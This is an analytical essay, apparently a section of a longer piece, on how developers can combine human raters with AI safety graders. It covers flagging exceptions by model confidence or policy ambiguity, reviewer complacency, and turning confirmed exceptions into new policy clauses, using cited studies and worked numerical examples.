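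|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (flagged at random) | 8 | 25 | −17 |
| 30 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 70 | 56 | 22 | +34 |
| 140 | 112 | 18 | +94 |
| 200 (every exception) | 160 | 15 | +145 |

If a rater catches a share $s$ of exceptions and wrongly overrides a share $f$ of ordinary answers, her review corrects more errors than it introduces when exceptions make up more than $f/(s+f)$ of the answers she sees. Here that threshold is 5.9%, about three times the share of exceptions among all answers.

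The table assumes that she behaves the same way when she knows an answer has been flagged. She might not, because a flag suggests that something is wrong. If she wrongly overrode 20% of the flagged ordinary answers instead of 5%, the gain would shrink from 94 to 40, and at 31% it would vanish.

#### Flags based on confidence

Computer scientists have studied this kind of division for years. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes learning to defer as a generalisation of this, in which declined cases go to an outside expert and the developer trains the model together with the rule for declining. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for the idea. Training the model and the rule together can help because the model doesn't need to be accurate on cases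 that the expert handles well.

A model's confidence can identify cases that people judge better than it does, at least in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a model with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took the majority verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. They also recruited 475 people online to judge the same sentences.

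| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 on which the model was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The combination labelled about 30 more sentences correctly than the model alone. The researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence because it did about best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. A range of other cut-offs also beat the model, though. The result is encouraging because people improved on the model despite being worse than it overall. But each sentence had a reference label from high-quality raters who could look up the facts, and most harmlessness ratings lack such a label.

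Using a model's raw confidence to choose which verdicts humans review can also be worse than having no review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) assigns dollar costs to moderation mistakes and human reviews, with a review costing about 64% as much as an uncaught mistake. On a set of English texts, accepting every verdict from GPT-4o-mini cost $127. Sending its least confident verdicts to reviewers cost $132 to $138, because this flagged over a third of the cases, most of which the model had already judged correctly.

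The researchers then trained a small second model to predict whether each verdict was right, using signals such as the probabilities of the possible answers, the grader's stated confidence, and whether the grader had called the case inconclusive. When this model chose the cases, reviewers saw 148 instead of more than 330, and the cost fell to $38. On videos, the cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $42 to $22. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cost was $42 when every verdict was trusted, $45 with the learned flags, and $80 with the simple ones.

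These costs assume that a reviewer corrects every mistake she sees and never overturns a correct verdict, so the real savings would be smaller. Mistakes were also common in the text test, where about one verdict in six was wrong. A signal that works at that error rate will be much worse at picking out exceptions that make up 2% of answers. Most of the paper's authors work for a company, Zefr, and they were testing their own method.

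#### Which preference pairs people should label

Developers face a similar problem with training data, where they have to decide which pairs of answers people should compare. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with the labels. People then checked some of the pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model disagreed or barely agreed with the label, because these were the most likely to be mislabelled. The researchers then repeated the process with the corrected labels. On two public datasets, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) and TL;DR (summaries), they matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels.

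This saves a lot of work if the aim is to reproduce human labels. It doesn't show that people improve on the machine's verdicts, because the human label was the standard for correctness, so a person could never be counted wrong. The labels in such datasets are also far from certain, since Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers often disagreed.

One step in the procedure could reverse correct labels on exceptional cases. When the reward model's scores very strongly contradicted a label, the researchers reversed the label without asking anybody, on the grounds that it was almost certainly a mistake. But a genuine exception can produce the same contradiction. Suppose the language model had correctly marked down the answer that gave the standard paracetamol dose to the man with liver failure. A reward model trained on thousands of ordinary dosage questions might score that answer highly, and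 the procedure would then replace the right label with the wrong one.

A developer also can't assume that a person will settle a doubtful safety case better than another model would. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two language models scored 80 samples of chatbots' reasoning and answers from 1 to 5 for the severity of any safety failure. For final answers, the models' scores correlated .82 with the people's, while the people's correlated .78 with one another's. For reasoning, the figures were .80 and .74. The differences and the sample are small, and the researchers didn't choose the samples for being exceptional cases. Still, a developer who wants a person to break ties would need other evidence for preferring a person to a model.

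#### Flags based on the policy's wording

Graders sometimes disagree because the rule is vague, not because the case is unusual. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Five language models then judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

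With such a rule, sending every disagreement to a person means reviewing nearly every answer. If a signal flagged 8,500 of the 10,000 answers and 190 of the 200 exceptions, the eager rater would have a net loss of about 264 correct verdicts. Rewriting the rule would make more sense.

A measure published in October 2026 could help a developer find the clauses that cause this trouble. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a policy's ambiguity as the amount of disagreement about how it applies to particular cases. Each rater says whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers no to both counts as half a vote for permission. If $\bar{x}$ is the average vote, the disagreement on that case is

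$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

The disagreement on a case is 0 if all raters agree and 1 if they split evenly. If 27 of 30 raters think the policy permits a case and three think it prohibits it, the disagreement is 0.36. The policy's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

Using people for this is expensive, so the researchers also tried raters simulated by a language model. On 20 university free-speech policies, the simulated raters' ranking had only a moderate correlation (.48) with the ranking from 30 people per policy, but this was much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was. The direct ratings came out in nearly the reverse order on a set of policies that the researchers had designed to mislead them.

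Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss ambiguity that appears only in cases no policy author would have anticipated. The method also can't find exceptions to a clear clause. If graders all agreed to refuse the request about the toddler in the hot car, the clause on criminal advice would have a low ambiguity score. Many of the 60 exceptions that never reach the rater in the worked example could be of this kind.

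A developer could look for exceptions among the unflagged answers by checking some at random. But only 60 of the 9,500 unflagged answers are exceptions, so a sample of 1,000 would include about six. The eager rater would find five of them and wrongly object to about 50 ordinary answers. A panel would therefore need to judge her objections before anyone acted on them.

### What reviewers do with the grader's advice

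Instead of flagging cases, a developer could have a person decide every case and show her the grader's verdict. The results of this approach have often been disappointing. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16.

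One reason may be that good advice makes people less careful. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, paid 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications used data on real people whose mathematical ability had been tested, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters received advice that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or they received no advice. Those who received advice knew how accurate it was and practised with it first.

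Recruiters with the 75% advice spent more time on each application than those with the 85% advice, and they were more accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that reflected their confidence, but not for the decision to interview or not. The evidence that better advice reduced effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to worse decisions. All three kinds of advice improved on no advice, and the perfect advice produced the best results.

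Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a simple model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when the advice leaves them in enough doubt. This would be a serious problem for safety review. If the grader is right about 9,800 of 10,000 answers, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading is right 98% of the time but misses all 200 exceptions she was there to catch. Flagging should help, because 28% of the flagged answers in the earlier example are exceptions, which gives her a good reason to read them.

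The form of the advice also matters. Jain and colleagues gave people various kinds of help from the model on the 280 difficult sentences. People relied on the model too much when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence. They did better when they saw only its search results and the evidence it had selected, and overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. As people became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer who tests a review tool only on new raters could easily keep using it after it has begun to make them less accurate.

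McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing an algorithm's advice around how people respond to it. The algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no, or make no recommendation. They tested different algorithms in an online experiment where people made 25 hiring decisions each. The best one was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only where they were uncertain. People who used it made better decisions than both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone.

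This suggests showing a safety rater the grader's verdict only on the kinds of request she tends to misjudge. If she often mistakes technical questions such as "how do I kill a process?" for violent ones, she would see the verdict on those. The developer would first need to know where she goes wrong, which again requires checked answers. The hiring task was also hypothetical, so it isn't clear that professional raters would respond the same way.

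### Turning confirmed exceptions into clauses

People can also correct the policy itself. Raters report apparent exceptions, a panel confirms some of them, and the policy writers add clauses to cover them. The grader then applies those clauses to every later case of the same kind, including those that nobody reviews.

Graders can supply some of the candidates. In the system that Bachar and colleagues built, the grader could mark a case inconclusive for either of two reasons. If evidence was missing, for example because a video had no transcript, the case would go to a senior reviewer. If the policy didn't settle the question, the case would go to the people who update the guidelines. Removing these two answers from the signals that predicted mistakes made the system more expensive to run, so they helped somewhat in predicting them. Raters would still have to find the clauses that are clear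 but give bad verdicts.

A new clause can do more harm than the exception it was meant to fix, so the developer should test it on old conversations first. Suppose the new clause forbids the chatbot to state the standard dose of a painkiller if the conversation mentions a serious illness. On the last 10,000 conversations, this corrects 12 answers and spoils 30, mostly for healthy users who had mentioned a relative's illness. Limiting the clause to the user's own illness corrects 11 and spoils two. The developer should then test the narrower clause on conversations not yet used, because it was fitted to these.

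They also need to know whether graders will read the clause consistently. In a study by He and colleagues, language models rewrote five ambiguous rules, and the researchers kept the versions that produced the least disagreement. The judge was a single model prompted with 12 ways of reading a rule, such as narrowly or broadly. Small wording changes reduced the disagreement to nearly zero on 5,000 conversations that hadn't been used for the rewriting.

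A consistent clause can still have the wrong meaning. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the rewritten version said that they must not "promote or condone" them. A neutral history of the slave trade might break the original rule but would satisfy the new version. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen versions with the originals saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He et al. accept that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what a rule's writers intended. People who understand the purpose of a clause would have to check the match.

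Clearer wording can also make a rule worse at handling novel requests. He and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both point out that vague language can help a rule cope with circumstances its writers didn't foresee. A clause telling the grader to depart from the policy whenever following it would endanger the user might cover the case of the toddler in the hot car, but graders would often disagree about when it applied. A long list of precise exceptions would produce more agreement but miss any case nobody had thought of. Some exceptions shouldn't be written into the policy at all, such as one for users who claim to be nurses, because anyone can make that claim.

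New clauses can also reduce the rater's contribution. Suppose they settle half of the 200 exceptions, and the signal still flags 500 answers and finds 70% of the remaining exceptions. The flagged answers now include 70 exceptions instead of 140, and the rater's contribution falls from 94 correct verdicts to 34. If fewer than 30 of the flagged answers are exceptions, her review will do more harm than good, so the developer would have to send her fewer cases or improve the flagging.
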